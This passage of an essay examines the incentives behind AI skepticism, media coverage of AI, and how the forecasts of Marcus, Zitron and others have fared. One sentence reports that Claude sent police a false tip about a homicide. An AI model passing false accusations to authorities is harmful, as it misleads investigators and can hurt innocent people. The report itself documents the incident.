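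How long the loss lasts depends on how many new subscribers he gains. Sacra's *Substack* estimated in about 2022 that writers on the platform lose 50% to 60% of their revenue to cancellations each year. At 50%, our writer was already losing 2,000 paying readers a year and gaining as many. If he keeps gaining 2,000 a year, the shortfall of 400 shrinks to 200 after a year and 100 after two. His change of mind costs him \$28,000 in the first year, \$14,000 in the second, and about \$56,000 in all.

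But suppose the new view also halves the number of people who join, because other skeptics no longer recommend him. His paying readership would then shrink toward 2,000 and his revenue toward \$140,000 a year, and both would stay there. He could lose far more from people who never sign up than from readers who cancel in anger, though the cancellations are easier for him to notice.

The most committed readers may also be the most likely both to pay and to take offense if a skeptic changes his mind. If 8,000 readers left, a tenth of the list, and they included 1,200 of the 4,000 who paid, revenue would fall by 30%. But a famous skeptic's change of mind would be news, and he might attract readers who had never considered paying him. The example gives a sense of how strong the pressure could be, but real losses could be much larger or smaller.

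### Newton's charge of false comfort

Newton described the two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay he published in Platformer in December 2024. He had just attended a conference in Berkeley with AI engineers and safety researchers, and thought people outside the field badly underestimated what those inside it were building. He feared that readers who keep hearing that AI is a bubble take "a kind of phony comfort" in the thought that it will soon disappear, and don't prepare for the harm it could do.

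He argued that AI wasn't about to disappear, pointing to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year. He also noted that GPT-4 could answer the questions Marcus had used to expose flaws in earlier models. As an example of harm, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said in an interview about the use of generative AI in cyberattacks that hostile attempts on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months.

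Newton objected to skeptics' effect on readers and didn't accuse them of holding their views for money. His complaint is still relevant to incentives because people will pay for comfort, so a writer can make a living by providing it, whether or not the comfort is justified.

Marcus disputed the suggestion in Newton's subtitle that his role was "fun". He said that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and LeCun had ridiculed him, and that their followers sent him a lot of hate mail. He said he wrote what he believed, "often at great personal cost", and had been saying it about neural networks since 1992. He also denied that skeptics comfort anyone, saying that most of them spend their time documenting risks. He said he would bet heavily on diminishing returns, but would not bet "the entire species", and he wanted governments to start preparing immediately.

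The ridicule is evidence against the idea that Marcus has simply taken the easiest path. But the role may still have helped him more than it has hurt him, because a public quarrel with Altman or Musk also attracts attention, which brings subscribers and invitations. Marcus acknowledged that he might be biased ("And maybe I am") because he was the target of the essay.

Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, by the technology critic Paris Marx, argues that some skeptics' careers suffer because of their views. The best-known example is probably Timnit Gebru, who left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

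Marx also thinks that technology journalists lean toward the industry they cover. He quotes the journalist Sam Harnett, who wrote that reporters' careers had depended on finding and promoting the next big gadget or app. He adds that Newton regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency, after deciding that almost everything he had written about it was either irrelevant or about things that lost people money. Newton sells subscriptions too, and Marx notes that Newton's answer to his critics was behind a paywall.

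Other replies criticized Casey Newton's division of skeptics into two camps. Dave Karpf wrote in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. Benjamin Riley, who wrote *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, asked Newton to name skeptics in the "fake" camp other than Marcus, and Newton named only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI. Newton still thought his framing was fair, according to *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, another reply that ran in Marcus's newsletter.

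Newton was right that the models would keep getting better. He was wrong to associate Marcus with the view that superintelligence may never come, since Newton himself reports that Marcus expects powerful AI by another method. Newton's description better suits some of Zitron's readers, although Craggs thinks Zitron offers them "some great comeuppance for the industry". Readers who want that aren't necessarily calm about AI. They may be frightened of it or have lost work to it, and want someone held responsible.

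### Books that predict rapid progress or catastrophe

Publishers also pay for books that are alarmed or optimistic about AI. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which predicts human-level AI by 2029, was a *New York Times* bestseller. So was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bestseller lists don't show earnings, and without sales figures for the skeptics' books nobody can say which forecast pays best. But a writer who wanted only to sell books would have no obvious reason to choose skepticism.

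Readers do not seem to punish failed forecasts, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Luu reports that Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kurzweil's claim to 86% accuracy is widely repeated, but Luu checked the same predictions and found 7% accuracy. Paul Ehrlich warned of mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and said in 1971 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He published *The Population Explosion* in 1990, and in 2015 he said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

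OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily three-hour technology show, in April 2026, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026). The founders of a show that people in the industry enjoy can hope to sell it to an AI company, but Zitron can't expect such an offer for *Better Offline*.

### Disclosure

Nutrition scientists have faced a similar problem, because many of them write popular books about the diets they study. John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski argued in *Disclosures in Nutrition Research* (2018) that disclosing industry funding, the usual practice, was not enough for the field. They wanted researchers to disclose income from such books, along with any advocacy work and strong dietary preferences that were relevant to an article. Bero and Grundy's objection to treating beliefs as conflicts of interest would apply to a preference for a vegan diet, but not to royalties, which are financial.

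AI researchers already disclose some of their financial interests in academic work. NeurIPS requires authors to declare their funding and competing interests, and the standard form that many medical journals use also covers royalties, consulting fees and payments for lectures. No comparable general rule covers people who make gloomy or excited forecasts about AI in newsletters, podcasts or books. In the United States, even writers who comment on particular companies' finances usually fall outside the rules for investment advisers, because the Supreme Court decided in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that genuine newsletters offering the same impersonal commentary to every reader need not register.

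Commentators and their editors decide for themselves what to disclose. When Zitron wrote about OpenAI for Scientific American, the author's note identified him as the chief executive of a technology and business public relations agency. On *Channels with Peter Kafka*, Kafka told listeners that Zitron, his guest, ran such a firm for a living. Neither introduction named any of the firm's clients, which a reader or listener would need to know to spot a conflict of interest.

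A skeptic could disclose most of what matters in a short statement: books under contract, the rough share of income from subscriptions, recent paid talks and who paid for them, clients in the industry, and investments that would gain or lose if the skeptic's forecast came true. An optimist with a book about superintelligence could disclose the same things.

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than when they could keep it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing discounted the advice, but not enough, and their estimates were worse than those of people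 who had heard no disclosure.

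## Do the news media reward contrarian views of AI?

Newspaper quotes and television interviews help skeptics who sell books and newsletters reach new readers. A common claim is that reporters covering AI seek out dissenters, so an expert who doubts AI gets more attention than an equally good one who doesn't. If so, the press rewards skepticism even before readers pay for it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but researchers have studied famous experts in other fields, and several groups have counted which people and topics appear in AI news.

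### Fame and accuracy among political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political experts' predictions in the mid-1980s and published the results two decades later. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, while Marquette Law School counts about 82,000 predictions. Both are probably right, because the experts gave a separate probability to each of three possible outcomes. An expert asked about a country's defense spending, for instance, might divide 100% among a rise, a fall and no real change.

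Tetlock checked whether events that experts called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and whether experts gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book of the same name, that the experts barely beat someone who gave every outcome a 33% chance, though they did beat Berkeley undergraduates. Neither long experience nor forecasting within their own specialty helped. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

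Tetlock found that the experts he called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust sweeping ones, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. He told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs had made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions but were clearly less accurate on average. Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern among economists.

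Famous experts tended to think more like hedgehogs. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less famous (0.28). The second correlation is modest. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 59% of the less balanced half of the experts would also be in the more famous half, compared with 50% if there were no connection. Marquette Law School's account describes fame as the only consistent predictor of accuracy, which is probably too strong, since Collins describes style of thinking that way. Tetlock adds that causation surely runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

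Tetlock gave Knowledge at Wharton a hypothetical example of how the media choose experts. A producer can book one who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia, or one who sees forces on both sides and expects little change. Tetlock thought the producer would obviously pick the first. He gave no count of real bookings.

A producer who wants a confident guest could book someone who predicts that AI progress is about to stop or someone who predicts superintelligence by next year, but would probably pass over someone who gives a stall a 20% chance and isn't sure about the rest. Tetlock said that hedgehogs include both "doomsters" and "boomsters". His results suggest that the press favors confident people at both extremes, much as the prize-sharing model of forecasting does, and they give no reason to expect more pessimists than optimists.

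The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), cautioned that the study doesn't show that experts are overconfident about the core findings of their fields, because Tetlock asked about controversial questions. When AI progress will slow is a question of that kind, unlike whether a single-layer perceptron can learn the two-input task.

### Climate contrarians

People who think the press favors dissenters often cite climate change. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. The contrarians came from three lists: speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, which disputes mainstream climate science; lead authors of a rival climate report; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation. The researchers searched for all 772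 names in about 100,000 English-language articles on climate change. Because only 224 of the contrarians had published research on the subject, they repeated the comparison with those 224 and the 224 most-cited scientists.

| People in each group | Outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | 49% more for contrarians |
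| 386 | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | 1% more for contrarians |
| 224 with published research | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | 5% more for contrarians |
| 224 with published research | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | 38% more for scientists |

(Petersen and colleagues print the third difference as 1%, but their own counts make it 5%.)

The widely quoted 49% figure comes largely from politicians, business people and other nonscientists appearing in blogs and smaller outlets. In leading outlets, contrarians with published research got less coverage than the most-cited scientists, but still a lot for people whose research had received less than a seventh as many citations.

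The main weakness is how Petersen and colleagues chose the two groups. People get onto DeSmog's list or a conference program partly because they speak in public, while a scientist can collect thousands of citations without talking to a reporter. The contrarians would probably have had more media coverage even if editors did not favor dissent. Petersen and colleagues accept much of this in an *Addendum* (2020), where they write that merely showing contrarians to be more visible would be "tautological", given the selection method. They add that they did not try to measure how being a contrarian affects visibility. They also did not look at context, so an article debunking a contrarian counts the same as one that treats him as an authority.

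The climate scientist Judith Curry, whom Petersen and colleagues counted as a contrarian, raised other objections in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'* (2019). She disputed the assumptions that public debate would benefit if highly cited scientists entered it and that scientists have special authority over policy. She objected most to a university press release in which Petersen said, "It's time to stop giving these people visibility". His counts alone can't justify that advice, which depends on whether the contrarians are wrong and on what readers lose by not hearing from them. Within weeks of publishing the study, Petersen and colleagues issued an *Author Correction* (2019) that removed individuals' names from their figures.

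The climate case is also hard to apply to AI because AI experts are much more divided. In surveys that Petersen and colleagues cite, only a few percent of climate researchers are dissenters, so a reporter who quotes one scientist from each side greatly overrepresents them. In AAAI's survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, so by that measure a reporter who quotes one doubter and one believer overrepresents the believers.

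Whether a skeptic is contrarian also depends on the claim. Most respondents in that survey doubted that scaling leads to AGI. Probably only a minority of researchers expect progress to stop within a year or two, and hardly any would say that AI is useless. A program that invites a skeptic could therefore be presenting a common view among researchers or a rare one, depending on the claim discussed.

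### Harsh critics seem more intelligent

Audiences may also take critics more seriously than enthusiasts. According to The Dish (2014), Teresa Amabile tested this by showing 55 students excerpts from two book reviews by the same reviewer in one issue of the *New York Times*, after removing the name and adjusting the language. *Brilliant but Cruel* (Amabile, 1983) found that people rated negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert than positive ones, even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. People also liked the negative reviewers less.

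People seem to know about this effect and use it. Thompson's *A Sad Fact of Life* cites an experiment as evidence that people become more negative when they want to look smart. The psychologist Bryan Gibson had 117 students watch a short film and write a review for a partner. He told some students to make the partner feel warmly toward them and told others to seem smart.

A skeptic who lists a new model's mistakes is writing something close to a bad review, so he may well seem cleverer than a colleague who praises the model. But Amabile's participants judged reviews of finished books, and people could judge forecasts differently. A lab leader who warns that AI might kill everyone is also being negative, and might seem cleverer for it while predicting rapid progress. Producers may also avoid guests whom viewers dislike.

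### Who gets quoted in AI news

Counts of sources in AI coverage mostly show reporters going to companies, which suggests that they don't look for dissenters above all. In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

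The pattern looked similar after ChatGPT's release. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The rest worked in universities, governments, charities and elsewhere. Of the people mentioned but not quoted, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% in civil society organizations.

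Barakat also noticed that the newspaper's reporters usually went to industry insiders to learn what a technology could do, and tended to present academics and nonprofit leaders as skeptics or contrarians regardless of what they said. Various articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". If this is typical, AI stories have a small but standing role for a dissenter. An academic could become known as a skeptic partly because reporters keep giving her that role.

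Her figures call for some caution because she doesn't say how many articles she read, and she works for a firm that studies the politics of technology and wants journalists to question the industry more. A source's employer is also a poor guide to what the source predicts. LeCun worked at Meta in early 2024, so she would have counted him as an industry voice even when he was quoted calling language models a dead end.

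Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, give a more balanced picture. They studied 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in a quality newspaper and a tabloid from each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland). Human coders recorded every interpretation of AI and who offered it. Journalists offered 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Business people therefore offered about 36% of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, and scientists about 31%.

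The coders put 16% of all interpretations in a category for AI's uncertainties and limits, which was second to progress at 35.5%. Doubt about AI was quite common, and reporters could supply much of it without calling a skeptic. When Zai and colleagues analyzed the same articles with software, the share for uncertainties and limits fell to 8.3%, and politicians appeared to be the leading voices. The software counted people whom articles named as well as people who spoke, which is a good reason to distrust counts of names.

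That problem also affects the biggest recent study, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-monitoring company Carma. The study covers 12,000 articles that 500 outlets in 37 markets published during 2025. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang 13%. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators.

The Altman figure is a share of the attention that went to AI leaders, and everyone Carma lists is an executive, so it doesn't compare Altman with Marcus or Bender. Coverage of Altman also includes criticism of him, and articles about his legal dispute with Musk would add to both men's totals without repeating a forecast from either. The 43% for chief executives is more relevant, and it suggests that the people who speak most often about AI in the news are people who sell it.

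### Whether sources change the tone

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) related the tone of news articles about AI to the sources they cited. They had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022 for whether costs or benefits dominated, and whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion.

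| People the article cites | Mostly benefits | Neither dominates | Mostly costs | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 71% | 8% | 21% | 52 |
| People with a stake, and others | 46% | 22% | 32% | 115 |
| Only others, or nobody | 12% | 17% | 71% | 41 |

Part of this gap must come from differences in the kinds of stories covered. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company and probably write a favorable story, while one investigating a wrongful arrest after a mistaken facial recognition match will call lawyers. The table can't show how much one more call would change the tone of a given story.

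Most articles included at least one source without a stake in AI's success. Vicsek and colleagues found a company source in 155 of the 208 articles and a researcher, programmer or other expert from outside companies in 134. Some of those outside experts were describing systems they were building themselves, so the people coding the articles counted them as having a stake too.

Vicsek and colleagues also found that journalists themselves supplied the negative opinions in the 21% of articles that cited only interested parties but emphasized AI's drawbacks. The share was 38% in the *New York Times* and 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*, so an author's chance of finding a sympathetic editor may depend a good deal on the newspaper.

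### Negative news is seldom a stall forecast

People who say the press favors AI skeptics often point to gloomy headlines. Coverage of AI is more negative in North America than in China, India or the Middle East. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to analyze 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 newspapers and broadcasters in these regions. They estimated that a North American article had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with roughly 13% to 15% in the other regions.

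But North American articles about other subjects were even more negative, at 40.8%. Piper and Pearman also had the models extract a moral from each story. North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5 points after they adjusted for general negativity. American and Canadian newspapers seem to cover most subjects negatively, and AI somewhat less so.

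The comparison is flawed because the printed instructions asked the models how each story portrayed AI, which makes little sense for stories about other topics. If the models got the same instructions for both kinds of article, the 40.8% and 33.1% figures don't measure quite the same thing. The difference between regions is more reliable because it compares only AI articles.

The definition of caution matters more for a stall forecast. Piper and Pearman's list of 13 cautionary words includes risk, safety, privacy, fairness and trust, but none that concern progress slowing down. An article in which Altman warned that his next model might be dangerous would probably count as cautionary, although his warning assumes that the model will be more capable.

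The same is true of the alarm that followed ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found nearly the same. Much of the increase concerned fraud, abuse and vague threats. Fraud with AI requires software that works, so these stories are closer to the opposite of a forecast that AI will stall.

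The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, found that reporters at three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil did not simply hype AI between 2020 and 2023, but did present its impact as unavoidable. Magalhães thinks this served the technology companies, and he wanted newspapers to give more space to people calling for radical resistance.

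The disappointment that Vicsek and colleagues found is the closest the coverage comes to forecasting a stall. More than half of the 208 articles they studied mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than grandiose ones, though most articles contained neither. One article cited the grand plans for IBM's Watson as a lesson in hubris. By contrast, only five articles mentioned the fear of mass job losses, and terms such as superintelligence were almost absent.

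Disappointment in this sense is about the past, however. Of the 41% of articles that compared the present with the future, the vast majority predicted that AI would improve in at least some respects. An article could therefore be both disappointed and optimistic, for example by describing chatbots as clumsy and quoting an engineer who says the next ones will be better. The study also ends five months before ChatGPT's release, when newspapers were paying less attention to AI than they had in 2019. Their low expectations were badly timed and may be a poor guide to what editors want now.

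Carma's figures are more recent and more positive. It rated 57% of the 2025 coverage as positive, and 69% of the coverage of AI investment, in a year when many people were talking about a bubble. Carma's sample covers many countries outside North America, so its results don't contradict Piper and Pearman's. But they suggest that editors in 2025 had plenty of good news about AI companies' finances, the subject on which Zitron is most pessimistic.

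### Marcus's complaint about executives' predictions

None of these studies compared how often the press repeats forecasts of rapid progress with how often it repeats forecasts of a stall. In September, Marcus (2026) argued in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that reporters pass on executives' predictions without checking how earlier ones turned out. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no answer.

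He criticized The Information, a technology news site, for reporting a set of Musk's forecasts without evaluating them, and *Time* for what he called a softball interview with Altman. He wanted reporters to ask, as political reporters would, why Musk so often errs in the direction that would help his share price. He named Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker* as journalists who do challenge executives.

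Marcus chose these examples himself, and he has an interest in the argument because journalists who checked executives' predictions would presumably call him more often. But the studies mostly support him. Industry sources dominated coverage in Britain in 2018 and in the *New York Times* in 2024. Among the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, those citing only people with a stake in the product were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as those citing only people without one. Nielsen also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found that most research describes AI coverage as largely positive.

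The opposite complaint is that critics get too much attention. Nielsen reports that many computer scientists in private companies complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Killer robots are a fear about AI's dangers, so even if these scientists are right, their complaint doesn't show that the press gives too much attention to people who expect AI to stall.

A few skeptics can still be very prominent when skepticism gets little space. Suppose 1,000 articles about AI quote three people each, and two thirds of the 3,000 quotes come from industry, as in Barakat's sample. If 400 people share the industry's 2,000 quotes, each gets five. If a tenth of the other 1,000 quotes come from doubters, and reporters keep calling the same five, each of those five gets 20. Readers then see 20 industry quotes for every one from a doubter, but the average doubter in the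 news is quoted four times as often as the average industry source.

AI news coverage seems to concentrate on a few scholars. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. The study didn't sort the scholars by their forecasts, so it doesn't show how many of the ten were skeptics.

Someone deciding what to say in public cares about his own chance of being quoted, which is hard to infer from the overall balance of coverage. In the example, 50 other researchers might hold the same doubts, and reporters might never call them. The average doubter would then receive fewer than two quotes, which is fewer than the average industry source. Only five doubters would gain much attention from their skepticism, and it would be hard to predict which five.

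To test whether reporters prefer doubters, a researcher would have to record AI researchers' views first and count their media appearances afterward. A good sample would be a few hundred who had published an opinion on scaling by 2020, when few of them were known to the public. If the doubters later appeared in the news more often than believers with similar jobs and citation counts, that would be evidence that the media reward dissent. Starting from a list of famous skeptics would repeat the mistake in the climate study.

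## How have prominent skeptics' forecasts turned out?

If a skeptic's audience and investments affect his forecasts, the effect should eventually show in his record. But a reader can score a forecast only if its deadline has passed or it names an ability that anyone can now test. "AI is a bubble" sets no deadline and names no such ability, so a skeptic who says it can wait decades without being proved wrong. Zitron, Marcus, LeCun and Brooks have each made some forecasts that can be scored.

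### Zitron's predictions

In September 2026, Luu, a programmer, published a review of Zitron's predictions. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of them, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts they came from. Luu dropped items that ChatGPT had misread and predictions that could hardly fail. For example, Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, but a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other, so Luu didn't count the prediction.

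Luu has little money in AI, and once interviewed at an AI lab and failed the phone screen. Luu also clearly despises Zitron's writing and graded it alone, which is a bigger concern. But Luu has been just as hard on Kurzweil, and gave the programmer Steve Yegge's forecasts a good score. Most of Zitron's results are also too clear-cut for Luu's dislike to affect the grade.

Luu, The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* and Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, between them quote or describe six forecasts that are specific enough to score:

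| Zitron's forecast | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is at or near its peak and isn't getting much more efficient (summer 2024) | Stall | Progress sped up, and the cost of GPT-4-level answers fell to about a thousandth |
| Models will keep making things up as often as in 2024, so they cannot get much better | Limit | They got much better |
| Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | Commercial | All three grew quickly |
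| Google's Gemini has no realistic chance of 500 million users by the end of the year | Commercial | It had 750 million |
| The coding tool Cursor will sell cheaply, and even \$10 billion is implausible | Commercial | It sold for \$60 billion |
| The AI bubble will burst by the end of June 2026 | Commercial | The deadline passed without a crash |

Luu checked the claim about the three large companies against their accounts:

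| | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2023 | Operating profit, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | \$135 billion | \$201 billion | \$47 billion | \$83 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | \$307 billion | \$403 billion | \$84 billion | \$129 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | \$228 billion | \$305 billion | \$101 billion | \$143 billion | 18% |

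Zitron said that none of these companies knew how to grow anymore, and their accounts directly contradict that. He could still argue that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. His evidence about Meta was a drop in Facebook's monthly users, apparently from the tracking firm Similarweb, but most other estimates showed the number rising.

The failed forecast that AI progress would stall also undermined the commercial forecasts. Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument that Zitron reasoned in 2024 that AI tools were expensive and not very useful, so AI companies would run out of investors' money unless the models improved a great deal. Piper thinks that was true, but the models then did improve that much. AI companies could still go bankrupt, but Zitron would need a different argument for why they will.

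Zitron was also very sure of himself. He said that someone at Google should have lost his job over the 500 million figure, and named the chief executive. Luu treats statements like that as near certainty and refers to the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. For each forecast it is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on average, and somebody who is 99% sure and wrong scores 0.98. Zitron doesn't publish percentages, and an angry columnist may not mean his insults as probabilities. But if he meant even 80%, six misses would give him an average of 0.64, much worse than answering 50% every time.

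### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus mostly forecasts that something dramatic won't happen, and he has done much better. In March 2024 he posted seven predictions for the year. He expected:

- seven to ten models as good as GPT-4
- no massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one
- price wars
- very little "moat" (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone
- no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up
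- modest lasting adoption by companies
- modest profits

Marcus was roughly right on every item except the second. He was right that GPT-5 wouldn't appear in 2024, since it came out in August 2025, but wrong that the year would bring no major advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and in December it announced o3, which Chollet called a breakthrough.

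His 25 predictions for 2025 included no AGI, modest or nonexistent profits from AI models, and continuing hallucinations. He also predicted that companies would promote agents heavily but that the agents would be far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. This list was good too, though the exceptions turned out to include programming, which is an enormous use.

Forecasts that next year will look much like this one are usually right, so skeptics deserve limited credit for them. Such forecasts were still worth making when prominent people were predicting the opposite. Musk, for example, wrongly forecast smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against that forecast, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to \$10 million.

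Marcus's forecasts that AI progress would stall have held up poorly. "Deep learning is hitting a wall" appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and in November 2024 he said that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Scaling laws imply diminishing returns, so the second claim is defensible in a technical sense. But most readers would have taken it to mean that models would soon stop getting much more useful, and models continued to do so.

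He has been right about hallucinations for years. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a researcher who asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model. The page worked, but it had so many factual errors that the researcher couldn't use it. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarized a report in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

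Zitron also started from models' tendency to make things up, but his forecast was wrong because he assumed this would keep them from becoming much more capable. Luu had noted in 2024 that a programmer could have a model rewrite its code in a loop until the code ran and passed its tests. The model still made things up, but the tests caught many of these errors. Marcus's forecast that models would keep making things up was therefore much safer than Zitron's forecast that they couldn't improve much.

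Marcus's commercial forecasts from 2023 were partly right. He recalls predicting that OpenAI would lose its lead because every company was using similar methods and data, and that price wars would follow and profits would be hard to find. OpenAI did lose its lead, and prices did collapse. The Argument cites an Epoch AI analysis finding that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. Marcus didn't foresee how much customers would spend. In an August 2023 essay, he asked whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud, and OpenAI alone now takes in about \$50 billion a year.

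He has also made forecasts that run to 2029. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists several, including slim profit margins and driverless taxis in fewer than half of the world's major cities. He also predicts that "pure" language models will still hallucinate, though other designs may do better. That forecast may be hard to test, since hardly anyone sells a pure language model.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

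Marcus's most useful forecast is a bet he made on December 30, 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give \$2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give \$20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, for instance \$1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a product that does it.

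At those odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is about 91%, since 0.91 × \$2,000 roughly equals 0.09 × \$20,000. Marcus would expect to profit if he thought Brundage's chance was any lower, so his acceptance shows very little about how doubtful he was. The terms also include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". A rough assessment of systems in December 2026 gives a higher number:

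| Task | What current systems do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists | Summarize long videos well, but may add things that didn't happen | Close |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Read a whole novel at once and discuss the characters' motives | Probably met |
| 3. Write newspaper-quality obituaries without invented facts | Write fluently, but some invented details slip through | Close |
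| 4. Master almost any new video game within hours | Play some games well; "almost any" is a very wide test | Unclear |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Draft good briefs, and other software can check that each case exists | Probably feasible |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a nonexpert | Write much longer programs, usually with some bugs | Not as worded |
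| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | No widely accepted example | Not shown |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | No widely accepted example | Not shown |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided | Have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics | Arguable |
| 10. Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Write computer-checkable proofs of new theorems | Probably met |

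The sixth task shows how much depends on wording. In January, Willison (2026) described a web browser that one engineer had built with a single AI agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code and displayed pages well, but one page was missing an image. In addition, an expert directed the agent, whereas the bet's terms specify a nonexpert. Models have improved since, but professional programmers rarely meet the "bug-free" standard in a program of that size.

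The tenth was originally much harder to judge, because a single published proof can rely on dozens of others that nobody has formalized. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that need only a little further reading. An AI system must convert 20 out of 20 such papers.

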